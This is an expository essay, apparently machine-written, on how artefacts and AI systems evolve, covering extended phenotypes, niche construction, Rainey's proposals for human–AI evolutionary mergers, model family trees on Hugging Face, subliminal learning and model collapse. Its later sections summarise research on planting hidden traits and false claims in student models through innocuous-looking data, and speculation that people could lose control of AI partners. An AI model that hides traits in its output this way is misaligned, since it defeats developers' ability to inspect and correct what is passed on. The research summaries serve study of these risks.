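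Some more recent work gives as much weight to patterns of contact as to the number of learners. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and computer-controlled learners develop virtual artefacts together. The most complex artefacts came from large populations whose groups were only partly connected. Partial contact may help because groups that do not see everything their neighbours make can keep different designs going long enough to combine them later. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review of experiments, also concludes that cumulative culture is more likely in larger or partially connected groups.

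## Artefacts as effects of their makers' genes

If an artefact is an effect of its makers' genes, it evolves only when some makers leave more descendants than others. Henrich's model instead tracks how many people learn to make nets, and leaves out how many children they raise.

Dawkins developed this idea in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). He argued that genes directly control only the making of proteins and affect everything else through longer chains of causes, from a beaver's teeth to the way it drags branches. He saw no reason to exclude effects outside the body. The phenotype, or observable traits, can therefore include the beaver's dam and even another animal's behaviour. For example, a parasitic worm that breeds in water makes infected crickets leap in and drown, so the leap is an effect of the worm's genes.

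### The beaver's dam, step by step

Suppose a beaver gene comes in two versions, or alleles, and beavers with one of them pack more mud onto their dams. Their dams are higher, so their ponds are deeper. The deeper water protects the entrance to the lodge, so wolves catch fewer of their young. Their young tend to carry the same allele, so both the allele and high dams become more common.

The dam has no offspring in this story, and it doesn't need any. But genetic differences between beavers must cause differences between dams, and those differences must change how many copies of the same genes survive. A formula that breeders use shows why both are necessary:

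$$R = h^2 S.$$

Here $S$ is how far the average height of successful parents' dams exceeds the average for all dams, counting each parent once for every young beaver it raises. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variation in dam height that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on. $R$ is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If the average dam is 150 cm high and successful parents' dams average 160 cm, $S$ is 10 cm. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation's dams will be 3 cm higher on average. If height depends only on the local timber, $h^2$ is zero and the average does not change, however useful high dams are. If high dams save no young, $S$ is zero and the genes for them do not spread. As with the red plough handles, the formula would mislead if high dams went with success without causing it, for example because rich valleys led to both higher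 dams and more food for the young.

Biologists usually infer that dams meet both conditions, because a complicated structure that helps its builder is hard to explain unless selection once favoured genes for building it. Birds' nests are a similar case. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* explains that nest-building will evolve if the capacity is heritable and better nests bring more reproductive success. But it also reports a looser definition of the extended phenotype, covering any change an organism makes to its surroundings that might influence its reproduction, which would include almost any human house.

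### Dawkins's limit

Dawkins himself wanted a much stricter definition. In a 2004 article, "Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended", he reserved the term "extended phenotype" for possible adaptations that benefit the alleles responsible for variation in them. For dams, this means that genes associated with good dams must survive at the expense of rival genes associated with bad ones. Baumard, André and colleagues (2023) quote this condition in *The gene’s-eye view of culture*, then dispute how it applies to people.

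Dawkins concluded that an architect's buildings do not qualify as part of her extended phenotype. Suppose one architect designs a tower and another a bungalow, and the tower makes its architect so rich that she raises more children. Her alleles become more common, but this isn't selection for towers unless some of those alleles made her design a tower rather than a bungalow. Her children may inherit a good sense of space, which would be just as useful for designing bungalows.

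This limit depends on facts about genes and buildings, so human artefacts could in principle meet Dawkins's condition. If some people inherited a strong preference for high ceilings, built them, and had more surviving children because of them, those ceilings would meet it.

| Artefact | Do makers' genetic differences cause differences between artefacts? | Do those differences change how common the same genes become? |
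|---|---|---|
| Beaver dam | Yes, by inference | Yes, by inference |
| Hand axe | Unknown | Unknown, though a good axe probably helped its owner |
| House | Not for particular designs, perhaps slightly for general features | A sound house may save children, but this favours no gene for its design |
| Language model | No known connection | No known connection |

The hand axe is the hardest of these to judge. For more than a million years, early humans made Acheulean hand axes, stones worked on both faces and often shaped like a teardrop. *The Acheulean handaxe* argues that genes could plausibly have controlled how people made them, because birds do comparably complex things under strong genetic influence. A young zebra finch needs several months of social learning to perfect its song, but songbirds that grow up in isolation still sing a simple one. Some birds build elaborate structures with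 little or no cultural learning, and adjust to the materials and conditions they find.

The comparison shows only that genetic control is possible. Nobody can test whether it occurred by raising an early human in isolation and watching what she does with a stone. Cultural attraction towards a form that suited the hand and the way stone breaks could also have kept the axes' shape stable.

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, are an easier case. They differ from one another because companies use different data, computing power and training methods. If a company replaced its engineers with equally skilled people who had different genomes, nobody would expect a different model for that reason. Human genes also cannot respond to one model before many others have replaced it, since a company that releases three models a year will release 84 in a human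 generation of 28 years.

### Niche construction

Artefacts can affect genetic evolution even if their design has no genetic basis. This point is central to *Niche Construction* (2003), in which John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman defined niche construction as the process by which organisms modify their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. The definition covers accidental effects as well as adaptations. *An introduction to niche construction theory* notes that seabird droppings can turn an island's shrubland into grassland, and that snails that eat lichens inside desert rocks produce soil. Neither effect is an adaptation or an extended phenotype, but both may change which plants and animals do well.

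Researchers who treat a beaver dam as an extended phenotype study how it affects the success of dam-building genes. Those who treat it as niche construction also study how the pond changes selection on the rest of the beaver's body and behaviour, and on other species. Beaver families may maintain a dam for decades, so later generations grow up beside a pond they did not make. Supporters of niche construction theory call this "ecological inheritance".

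Their best-known human example is dairy farming. Babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can. Where people took up dairy farming, alleles that let adults digest lactose became an advantage and spread. These alleles had not caused dairy farming, and no gene for it was necessary, because people learned it from one another.

Biologists accept that such things happen but disagree about whether they require a new theory. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), which Laland wrote with four sceptics, sets out the disagreement. The sceptics define evolution as a change in the frequency of DNA sequences, and recognise four processes that produce it: selection, mutation, migration and chance. In their view, dairy farming causes selection, just as a change in climate would, but does not alter gene frequencies in any other way.

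Laland replies that a change in climate doesn't depend on what organisms do, whereas farmers and beavers push their surroundings in particular directions, and may do so more as their populations change. In models that include this feedback, evolution may respond late to a resource that builds up over generations, and then continue after the original pressure has gone. A building habit that in itself lowers fitness can also spread in these models, by accompanying other traits that do well in the altered environment. Laland points out that biologists long favoured the mistaken hypothesis that the lactose alleles had spread before dairying, and says that researchers sympathetic to his approach helped to correct it.

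The sceptics don't think an old mistake counts against standard theory, because it can explain the corrected history. They would be persuaded by a successful prediction that standard theory could not explain. Laland thinks this is the wrong test, because a framework can be useful by leading researchers to questions they would otherwise neglect. The sceptics also object that the definition of niche construction covers everything an organism does, which makes it odd to claim that biologists have neglected the subject. Dawkins wanted to abandon the phrase.

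The sceptics have the stronger case on whether a new theory is needed, since both sides agree that researchers can study these cases without one. But the concept of niche construction is useful for human artefacts, because it covers the many that fail Dawkins's test but still affect who survives. A heated house could weaken selection for tolerance of cold, whoever designed it. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that AI systems can also influence the conditions in which humans evolve, by mediating communication and decisions. That would be niche construction even though no engineer's genes determine how the systems work. Niche construction would not explain why the house or the AI system has its particular design.

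### Tools for evolved goals

Baumard and colleagues try to explain design as well, and they think Dawkins drew his limit in the wrong place. They argue that many cultural products, including make-up, rituals and constitutions, are extended phenotypes. Genes help to build minds that want such things as food, mates and a good reputation, and that have general abilities such as memory and planning. People then make whatever seems to serve those goals where they live, so genes don't specify the products themselves. The claim that genes "build" culture is a metaphor, as Baumard and colleagues explain in another version of the same chapter.

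The argument starts from plasticity, the capacity of an organism to respond differently in different conditions. The bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is not. Its genes provide a mechanism for responding rather than a fixed response. In some cases the range of responses is open-ended, as when an immune system produces antibodies against a germ that no ancestor encountered.

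Bowerbirds provide the best evidence that this reasoning can apply to artefacts. Males attract females by building bowers and decorating them with up to several thousand objects. The designs vary greatly between individuals and populations, and birds that live near people use plastic chips, coins, nails and rifle shells. A bower decorated with plastic is still an adaptive display, even though no bowerbird gene evolved for collecting plastic. Similarly, apes that normally build nests from vegetation will use shredded newspaper or cotton sheets.

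Rivals also shape a male's bower. When researchers gave some males extra berries, other males destroyed more of the recipients' bowers. Males that can take decorations freely do not use more than usual, apparently to avoid such attacks. Baumard and colleagues therefore call a bower a joint phenotype, because its form depends on the genes of several birds with conflicting interests. They interpret Notre-Dame in Paris similarly. Senior clergy presumably wanted the most imposing cathedral possible, while the people who paid for it also had to buy food and defend the city.

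The account does not require memes or any other cultural replicator. New generations find houses, tools and songs already there and use, alter or abandon them for their own purposes, as hermit crabs move into shells that earlier crabs have remodelled. A cathedral built for worship, for example, may survive because tourists like it. Artefacts can therefore persist from one generation to the next without copying themselves.

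This is a plausible explanation of why people make artefacts and of some broad features that artefacts share. Houses keep out rain because people everywhere dislike being wet and cold. But Baumard and colleagues change the comparison in Dawkins's test. Dawkins compares genes associated with good dams to those associated with bad dams. Baumard and colleagues say that writing is an extended phenotype because genes associated with more communication did better than genes associated with less. The hand axe, the house and the language model all pass this looser test because each serves some human goal, but the test no longer distinguishes one design from another.

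A general capacity to invent does not determine what people invent. A desire for status may lead one person to pay for a cathedral and another to buy a car. Typists' evolved goals did not determine whether they used QWERTY or Dvorak keyboards. Baumard and colleagues agree that no genes evolved to code for the content of *Harry Potter*. They can still explain some differences between artefacts by bargaining between interested parties, as at Notre-Dame. That explanation depends on what each party wanted and could afford, and it would work equally well if their wishes came from upbringing instead of genes. To explain why one keyboard or cathedral differs from another, we still need the history of designs, learners and markets.

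Bowers are also more closely connected to reproduction than most human artefacts are. If a male with a better bower mates more often and his sons inherit his skill, selection can improve the skill without ever acting on a preference for plastic. Make-up may be a comparable human case, but that would require evidence that using it leads people to have more children. Baumard and colleagues claim that the mind which produces culture is an adaptation, not that every cultural product is adaptive.

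Their account implies that an AI system has no evolutionary interests of its own. In the gene's-eye view, interests belong to the genes that an effect helps to copy. A language model is an effect of human minds, as a dam is an effect of beavers. This comparison holds only as long as the evolving population consists of people, and it fails if AI designs form evolving lineages of their own.

Even a system without interests of its own may fail to serve anyone's genes. People pursue goals that helped their ancestors reproduce, but they can now satisfy many of them without reproducing. Sugar-free drinks provide sweetness without energy, and contraceptives allow sex without children. An AI companion could similarly satisfy a wish for company and leave its user with fewer descendants. Artefacts may also serve one person at another's expense. Baumard and colleagues give the example of rain-making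 rituals, which bring no rain and cost clients money but earn a good living for the specialists who perform them. An AI product could likewise benefit the company that sells it and harm its customers.

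## Whether people and their artefacts evolve as one system

Baumard and colleagues treat artefacts as means to goals that people already have. An older view is that people and artefacts depend on each other so closely that they evolve as one system, and that people may not remain in charge of it.

### Butler's machines

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, in June 1863. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He also suggested that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals and plants. For example, he wrote that watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that clocks might one day become extinct as watches replaced them.

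Butler argued that people and machines depended on each other. People would suffer terribly if all their animals died, and machines would be at least as badly off without people to build, fuel and repair them. He expected machines to become the masters eventually, but to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would still depend on people. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine and says that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

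Machines do not breed, and Butler admitted that they relied on people to continue their species. He gave a better answer to this objection in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel that grew out of his letter. A writer in the novel points out that red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The writer argues that the bee is part of that system, and that people are part of the machines' system in the same way. He adds that we should not expect one steam engine to give birth to another, since different machines make each part and the parts are put together later.

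The clover comparison shows that a thing can reproduce with another species' help. This agrees with Godfrey-Smith's standard, by which a new plough is the offspring of an old one if a smith measured the old one to make it. But clover and bees are separate lineages, since a bumblebee's young are bumblebees whatever flowers it visited. The comparison therefore supports treating people and artefacts as two populations that help each other, not as a single evolving system. Another writer in *Erewhon* takes the opposite view, that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies, which is close to the idea of the extended phenotype.

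### Technium, third replicator and technospecies

The American writer Kevin Kelly calls technology as a whole the "technium". In *Humans Are the Sex Organs of Technology*, an essay on his website The Technium, he claims that it has its own agenda even though it needs people to reproduce it. He argues that human culture likewise has its own aims, despite depending on living bodies. Chips already help to design chips, and robots help to build robots. Technology also makes people richer and gives them more leisure, which leads to more technology. Kelly concedes that no technology yet reproduces by itself.

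The feedback he describes is plausible, but it doesn't require an agenda, just as a fire needs none to produce the heat that sets more wood alight. The technium as a whole also cannot evolve by selection, because there is only one, with no rivals that leave more or fewer offspring.

Susan Blackmore's version does identify a population. In talks and essays from 2008 onwards, she proposed that genes and memes had been joined by a third replicator, digital information that machines copy, vary and select without people. This information would have evolving lineages of its own, which could harm people as easily as help them.

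The computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee uses the term "technospecies" on the website of his book *Plato and the Nerd*. A member of a technospecies is a program or set of programs running on a network. Lee's main example is Wikipedia, which responds to signals, consumes electricity and repairs some of the damage by vandals. Such systems benefit people, who maintain and extend them in return.

Lee developed this view in response to Dennett, who had used software as a standard example of top-down intelligent design. Lee agrees that an engineer decides everything a lift controller does. But he thinks nobody designed Wikipedia or a banking system this way, because people built them from older components over decades, with many failures. On his account, a programmer is partly a designer and partly a breeder who crosses existing programs. Competition between programs can also be deliberate. From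 about 1995, Microsoft gave away its web browser with Windows to kill off rival browsers, and few survived.

Lee calls the relationship "a classic symbiosis" and offers as evidence that people would be in trouble if their computerised banks failed. This shows that people depend on the technology, but it is little evidence about reproduction. Wikipedia is an awkward example of a thing that must "procreate or die", because it has succeeded mainly by lasting, more like Dennett's long-lived bridge than like clover.

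*The Symbiosis Concept Applied to the Human Technological Culture* (Wobbes, 2024) starts from the biologist Lynn Margulis's argument that complex cells arose when separate microbes came to live together permanently. Her example sets a much higher standard than Lee's, because those microbes came to reproduce as a single organism.

### Dependence, influence and shared reproduction

"Symbiosis" can therefore refer to at least three relationships, each of which needs different evidence.

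- In mutual dependence, each side would do badly without the other. A hospital and a power station may depend on each other without either of them evolving.
- In mutual influence on evolution, changes on each side alter selection on the other, but each side keeps its own line of descent. Clover and bumblebees are an example.
- In shared reproduction, the partners leave joint offspring, so selection can favour one partnership over another.

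People and their artefacts form a single unit of selection only if they reproduce together. When things that once reproduced separately come to form such a unit, biologists call the change a transition in individuality.

Farming shows that people, crops and machines can influence one another greatly without reproducing together. Oregon State University's *The Symbiotic Technobiosphere* describes how people learned to plough, plant and harvest while artificial selection changed the seeds of their crops. Modern maize suits management by machine, and farmers' machines and methods have changed as well. But maize and harvesters are still produced separately, one from seed and the other in factories.

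### Milk and human genes

Human genes can also change in response to human practices. Researchers call this gene-culture coevolution when genetic and cultural changes affect each other. The standard example is dairying. After people took it up, the ability to digest lactose as an adult (lactase persistence) spread.

In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, Richard Evershed and colleagues (2022) tested whether the ability to digest milk as adults helped people more when they used more milk. They mapped 9,000 years of milk use from about 7,000 fat residues in pottery from more than 550 sites, and compared the map with the spread of the main European allele in ancient DNA. Europeans had used milk widely since the first farmers arrived, but the allele was uncommon until around 1000 BC. A model in which selection rose and fell with milk use explained the allele's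 spread no better than one in which selection was constant.

The researchers also looked at 500,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. People with the allele drank hardly more milk than people without it and were not consistently healthier or more fertile. Milk seems to do little harm to most well-fed adults who cannot digest lactose.

Evershed and colleagues propose that drinking milk became dangerous in a crisis for people who could not digest lactose. Undigested lactose can cause diarrhoea, which is unpleasant for a healthy person but can kill someone who is starving or already ill. Their proxies for famine and infection, including population swings and settlement density, explained the spread of the lactase persistence allele better than the amount of milk people used. These measures are indirect, since dense settlement changes many things besides disease, but the finding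 counts against the idea that selection simply increased with milk use.

The case is strong evidence that a practice can alter human genes. The evidence that genes influence the practice is weaker, at least in modern Britain, where people's genes barely predict how much milk they drink. Dairying people also don't reproduce as a unit with their animals and tools. A herder's daughter who carries the allele may marry into a village of fishermen and leave the cows and milk pots behind.

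### Rainey's test

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, asks what it would take for a person and an artefact to evolve as one. Such pairs must vary, reproduce as pairs and pass on their traits to new pairs, and differences between pairs must affect how many new pairs they produce. These conditions are not met if people have children and engineers update machines separately.

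The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey illustrates this with an experiment on two nearly identical strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal numbers of each into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities that were closest to half red and half green and discarded the rest. They then took two samples of about 100 cells from each survivor to start 60 new communities.

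The green cells grew slightly faster. When the researchers chose the 30 survivors at random, they took over the communities within 35 rounds. When the researchers chose by colour, the communities stayed mixed. Selection among communities overcame selection among cells, even though the two strains had no tendency to cooperate.

The communities reproduced only because the researchers moved them. Rainey calls such an outside arrangement a scaffold. Inheritance was also poor at first, because a random sample of 100 cells from an even mixture is typically off by five percentage points. Rainey expects further selection to favour cells that interact in ways that restore the mixture. Such interactions evolved in computer models by Guilhem Doulcier and colleagues, and the communities continued to resemble their parents after the scaffold was gone. The experiment with real bacteria did not reach this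 stage.

A law could provide a similar scaffold for people and AI. Suppose it required everyone to carry an AI device, and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto a new device for each child. The device would not need genes or the ability to copy itself, because the law would ensure that person and device had joint descendants.

Rainey considers whether the argument would apply equally to hammers, which people have made and passed on for a long time. He thinks AI is different because it learns from its user and responds immediately, so dependence can grow quickly. AI is also easier to copy, which may be an even more important difference. A smith with four children can leave his forge to only one of them unless the family builds more, but he could give each child a complete copy of his AI assistant.

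### Three routes to a merger

Rainey's 2026 article *Autogenic transitions in individuality* uses "autogenic" to mean that the new partner comes from within the lineage it later joins. Transmissible cancers show that a lineage can produce a new, independent lineage. A tumour that began in the cells of a single dog now spreads between dogs and has evolved separately for a very long time. It has remained a parasite, so it is a precedent for separation but not for merger. Rainey describes three routes by which AI might go further.

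Today's large language models broadly fit the description of AI that persists without reproducing. Companies retrain and update them, and improvements carry over into later versions, but the models do not reproduce independently. Any effect they have on who has more children would be niche construction. Rainey considers an extreme case in which institutions let people reproduce only if they are paired with a particular AI system. Reproductive success would then depend on the partnership, but only the people would reproduce.

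If AI lineages replicated and formed partnerships with people, the AI systems would have their own variation and descendants. A partnership might benefit both sides, but it could also break down, since what helps an AI lineage spread may harm its users. Rainey expects such partnerships to need policing, sanctions or a free choice of partners, as many biological ones do. The way the AI spreads would also matter. If it can copy itself into any household, its success doesn't depend on how many children its present users raise, but it would depend on this much more if the AI passed only from parents to children.

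Rainey regards AI passed from parents to children as the clearest candidate for a merger of people and AI. Something like this already happens when a child gets a parent's old phone, with its apps and subscriptions, or a new one with the same accounts. He suggests that inheritance from one parent might work best, as it does for mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. He also worries that a government or religious group could serve its own ends by altering what the devices pass on.

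| Route | What exists now | What is missing for a joint lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Widely used models that companies update | Reproduction of person and AI together |
| Replicating AI lineages | Experiments with digital organisms and AI agents | Independent AI lineages that stay with particular people and their descendants |
| AI passed to children | Some families hand on devices, apps and data | Reliable copying, lasting resemblance and an effect on the number of descendants |

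Lasting resemblance may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. Suppose researchers score family AI assistants on the quality of their health advice, and the average is 50. If families with better assistants raise more children, the average among parents, weighted by number of children, might be 52. The 2-point difference is $S$ in the breeders' formula used earlier for beaver dams. If every child receives a copy of its parents' assistant that never changes, the next generation's average will rise by the full 2 points.

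Now suppose the company updates all the assistants once a year, and each update removes a fifth of the difference between each family's assistant and the average. After a human generation of 28 years, only $0.8^{28}$, or about 0.2%, of the difference is left, and selection among families adds 0.004 points. Even if each update preserved 95% of the difference, less than a quarter would remain. The updates may have greatly improved everyone's assistant in the meantime, but that improvement would come from the engineers' work rather than selection among families.

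### The partner that becomes the mitochondrion

Rainey and Michael Hochberg discuss this question in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), an opinion article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they point to early signs. AI systems already affect people's choice of partner, careers and access to education. People train AI, which then shapes their behaviour, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. In one possible future, people would supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

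These signs are evidence of dependence and influence. If AI affects who meets whom, it may well affect who has children, but none of the signs involves people and AI producing offspring together.

The complex cell arose from a merger between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* argues that people could similarly end up in an essential but subordinate role. Once selection acts on the whole, control does not depend on which partner came first or created the other.

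The warning is theoretically sound, but the cell is an imperfect example. Biologists often describe the archaeon as the host that took in the bacterium. If that is right, the partner that began the merger ended up governing it. The history shows that partners can become very unequal, but not that a founder lost control. How people would lose control also needs explaining, since they can currently switch to another AI system, whereas a mitochondrion cannot switch cells.

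Hochberg is less gloomy about such a transformation. He describes it as not "necessarily threatening", because the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, which led to more complex and stable forms of life. But a part can still lose out when the whole becomes more stable, as the bacterium's lost genes show.

### Replies and extensions

Shi's response to Rainey and Hochberg, *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (September 2026), supplements their account without rejecting it. Shi argues that an evolutionary individual need not be a single thinker. Many biological collectives evolve as units without thinking as one, and a person and an AI system could come to think together without having joint descendants.

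Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, from the occasional use of a tool to a shared system of memory and thought. A navigation app can become indispensable and still be an outside aid. At the highest level, a user's recollections would change the AI's record of events, the record would change what the user later remembered or inferred, and the user would be able to correct the record. Shi considers this level unproven. The distinction is useful because reliance on AI for memory is often the most striking sign of closeness but provides no evidence about reproduction.

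Businesses could offer a quicker route than families. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt notes that most organisations do not regularly produce offspring, because training people and transferring a structure is expensive. AI agents could make this cheap. A firm could found a second firm much like itself by copying the agents that hold its knowledge and routines and hiring new staff to work with the copies. Firms that earned too little could not afford this. Schönfeldt calls these results preliminary.

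Such firms could meet the test, and they might reproduce far more often than people do. Rainey thinks they would probably select, train and keep staff who complied with the AI's routines. But employees would join by being hired, and their children would not inherit their jobs. Schönfeldt suggests that a successful firm would raise its members' evolutionary fitness, which for people means having more descendants, not higher pay. If Nettle is right that demanding careers can reduce births, success at work might lower it instead. The firm could therefore become a unit of selection without human reproduction becoming tied to AI reproduction.

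### What would count as evidence

Rainey's 2023 article calls mergers between people and AI "imminently realizable", meaning that societies could soon arrange them. His 2026 article describes the analysis as speculative. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that the analysis sets out how to recognise a merger but does not predict one.

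Researchers could test whether families and their AI assistants form a joint lineage by comparing the assistants of parents and their grown-up children. These would have to resemble each other more than the assistants of unrelated people with the same language, income and provider. Differences between inherited assistants would also have to cause differences in how many children people raised and passed copies on to. The evidence would be stronger still if people and their assistants kept reproducing together after a law requiring the copying had lapsed, as the modelled bacteria did without their scaffold. If children's assistants mostly resembled their friends' assistants, or whatever the leading company had released that year, the idea of a joint lineage would be wrong for those families.

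Firms could provide an answer sooner. For firms and their AI routines to evolve as one system, a parent firm's routines would have to persist in its offshoots, and offshoots with some routines would have to found more new firms than offshoots with others. If firms instead bought the same models and copied one another's methods, a useful routine could spread as Courtois's left-hand bell did among cornets, without any line of firms reproducing faster than the rest.

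## Copying, variation and selection among AI systems

Even if people and AI systems never reproduce together, AI systems could evolve as lineages of their own. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) claims that they already meet the requirements for this: people can copy models, the models differ, and developers are more likely to reuse the ones that perform well. These are Lewontin's three conditions, and current practice meets some much better than others.

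A language model consists mainly of its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's output. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it exactly.

Developers can make a new model from an old one in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they copy the old model's weights exactly and continue training on a smaller set of data, such as legal documents. In distillation, they train a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher" model, which they can do without the teacher's weights.

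### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on the site and drew family trees from developers' records of which model they had started from. Some lines of descent are nearly 40 generations long. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen children, of which thirteen are quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, and five are fine-tuned. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children.

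Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, the short descriptions that list details such as a model's licence, languages and task. Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more like each other than like the parent, which would not happen if each child inherited the parent's traits with only random mutations.

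Suppose a parent has ten tags and each child changes four of them, so each child shares six with the parent. If the changes are random, two siblings share about 3.6 tags on average. But if both children make the same three changes and one different change each, they share eight. Developers seem to change models in similar ways, as smiths do when they all bend a straight handle.

The direction of these changes is consistent. About 15% of fine-tuned models have a different licence from their parent, usually because a developer has replaced a company's restrictive licence with a more permissive one, perhaps sometimes in breach of the original terms. Laufer and colleagues found a single ordering of the 20 most common licences that 84% of the changes follow. Fine-tuned models also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English, and to have documentation about half as long.

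Laufer and colleagues may be right to attribute these trends to pressures from the market and from developers' habits, but the trends are not evidence of selection. They are differences between child models and their parents, so they belong to the transmission term in the Price equation. Licences would become more permissive in this way even if every model had exactly one child.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), however, found that models with open-use licences account for a shrinking share of downloads on Hugging Face, and that models whose licences restrict how people may use them have mostly taken their place. Developers may be loosening licences while users increasingly download models with tighter ones, much as Nettle's singers could prefer complicated songs and still simplify them. But download counts don't measure how many new models are derived from a model, and people may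 choose a model for its abilities and ignore its licence.

Metadata are also only labels, so a model's licence can change while its weights stay the same. Fine-tuning software often writes part of the documentation automatically, which may make siblings look more alike than they are. Fine-tuning itself is better evidence for heredity, since every child starts with an exact copy of its parent's weights. The trees leave out closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, whose makers keep the weights private and need not reveal which earlier model they started from.

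### Inheritance through outputs

A model can also inherit traits from text that another model has written, even if the text seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, for example, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction, but it began to name the owl as its favourite animal. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that the effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning, but not when teacher and student came from different base models.

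Researchers soon disagreed about how general the effect is. Much of the dispute concerns low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. A table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers. A rank-1 LoRA builds its correction from one column and one row, a total of 8,000 numbers, and a rank-8 LoRA uses 64,000.

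In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning was strongest at middling LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on context. In one test, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the standard opening instruction used in training, but in only 13% when given none. They concluded that subliminal learning was too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

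The conclusion about rank depended on the learning rate. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, chose the best learning rate for each rank and found that the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student, whose weights were all free to change. Full fine-tuning needed far more examples to produce a similar effect.

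Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also transmitted the trait with full fine-tuning. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to the teacher's internal activity while it wrote, instead of giving it an instruction. Biases then passed to students in four model families, including two where instructions had not worked, Llama and Phi. Students also became slightly more likely to produce whole phrases, such as the false claim that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple.

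Subliminal learning therefore occurs with more than one training method, although its strength varies enormously between methods. But Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models, so this kind of inheritance works best between closely related models.

It also weakens developers' control over what they pass on. Anna, the smith who measured an old plough, could have seen the twist she copied, which came from a chipped anvil, but a developer who reads a list of numbers cannot see a fondness for cats in it. The experiments cover only a single step from teacher to student, so they do not show whether such traits would last in a lineage. Xie and Hu suggest testing whether the traits survive several rounds of distillation.

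### When models train on model output

Repeated training on model output has a better-known risk, model collapse, in which each generation is worse or less varied than the last. Suppose each model in a line trains only on 1,000 sentences written by the model before it, and the first model uses a rare expression in one sentence per 1,000 on average. There is a 37% chance that none of its 1,000 sentences contains the expression, in which case no later model in the line can learn it. The process is the same as in the neutral model of pottery motifs if potters never invent new ones.

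Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is, partly because they mean different things by "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including a catastrophic rise in error, any rise in error, and the loss of rare cases. In one study of generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while another group took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

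The most alarming results come from experiments that discard all the old data after each round of training. When researchers keep the original data and add each model's output to it, the error generally stays within bounds. Schaeffer and colleagues think this is closer to what companies do, since existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a precise condition, for a simple statistical model, under which repeated training still arrives at the truth without distinguishing real data from generated data. The risk looks larger under the stricter definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data.

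Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how quickly. The most likely harm to a lineage of models is therefore a gradual loss of variety, which developers can slow by keeping human writing in the training data.

### Proposing, testing and keeping

Developers create new variants by changing a model's data, training method or design, or by merging the weights of several models. Language models can now propose changes too. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses them to improve computer programs. A person supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. The language models suggest edits, and the system runs and scores each edited program and stores promising ones in a database. It includes some of these programs in later requests to the language models, so a new program can draw on several parents.

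AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the standard method's 49. It also sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of language models that suggests AlphaEvolve's edits. The system has therefore helped to produce its own successors, though engineers decided whether to use the result.

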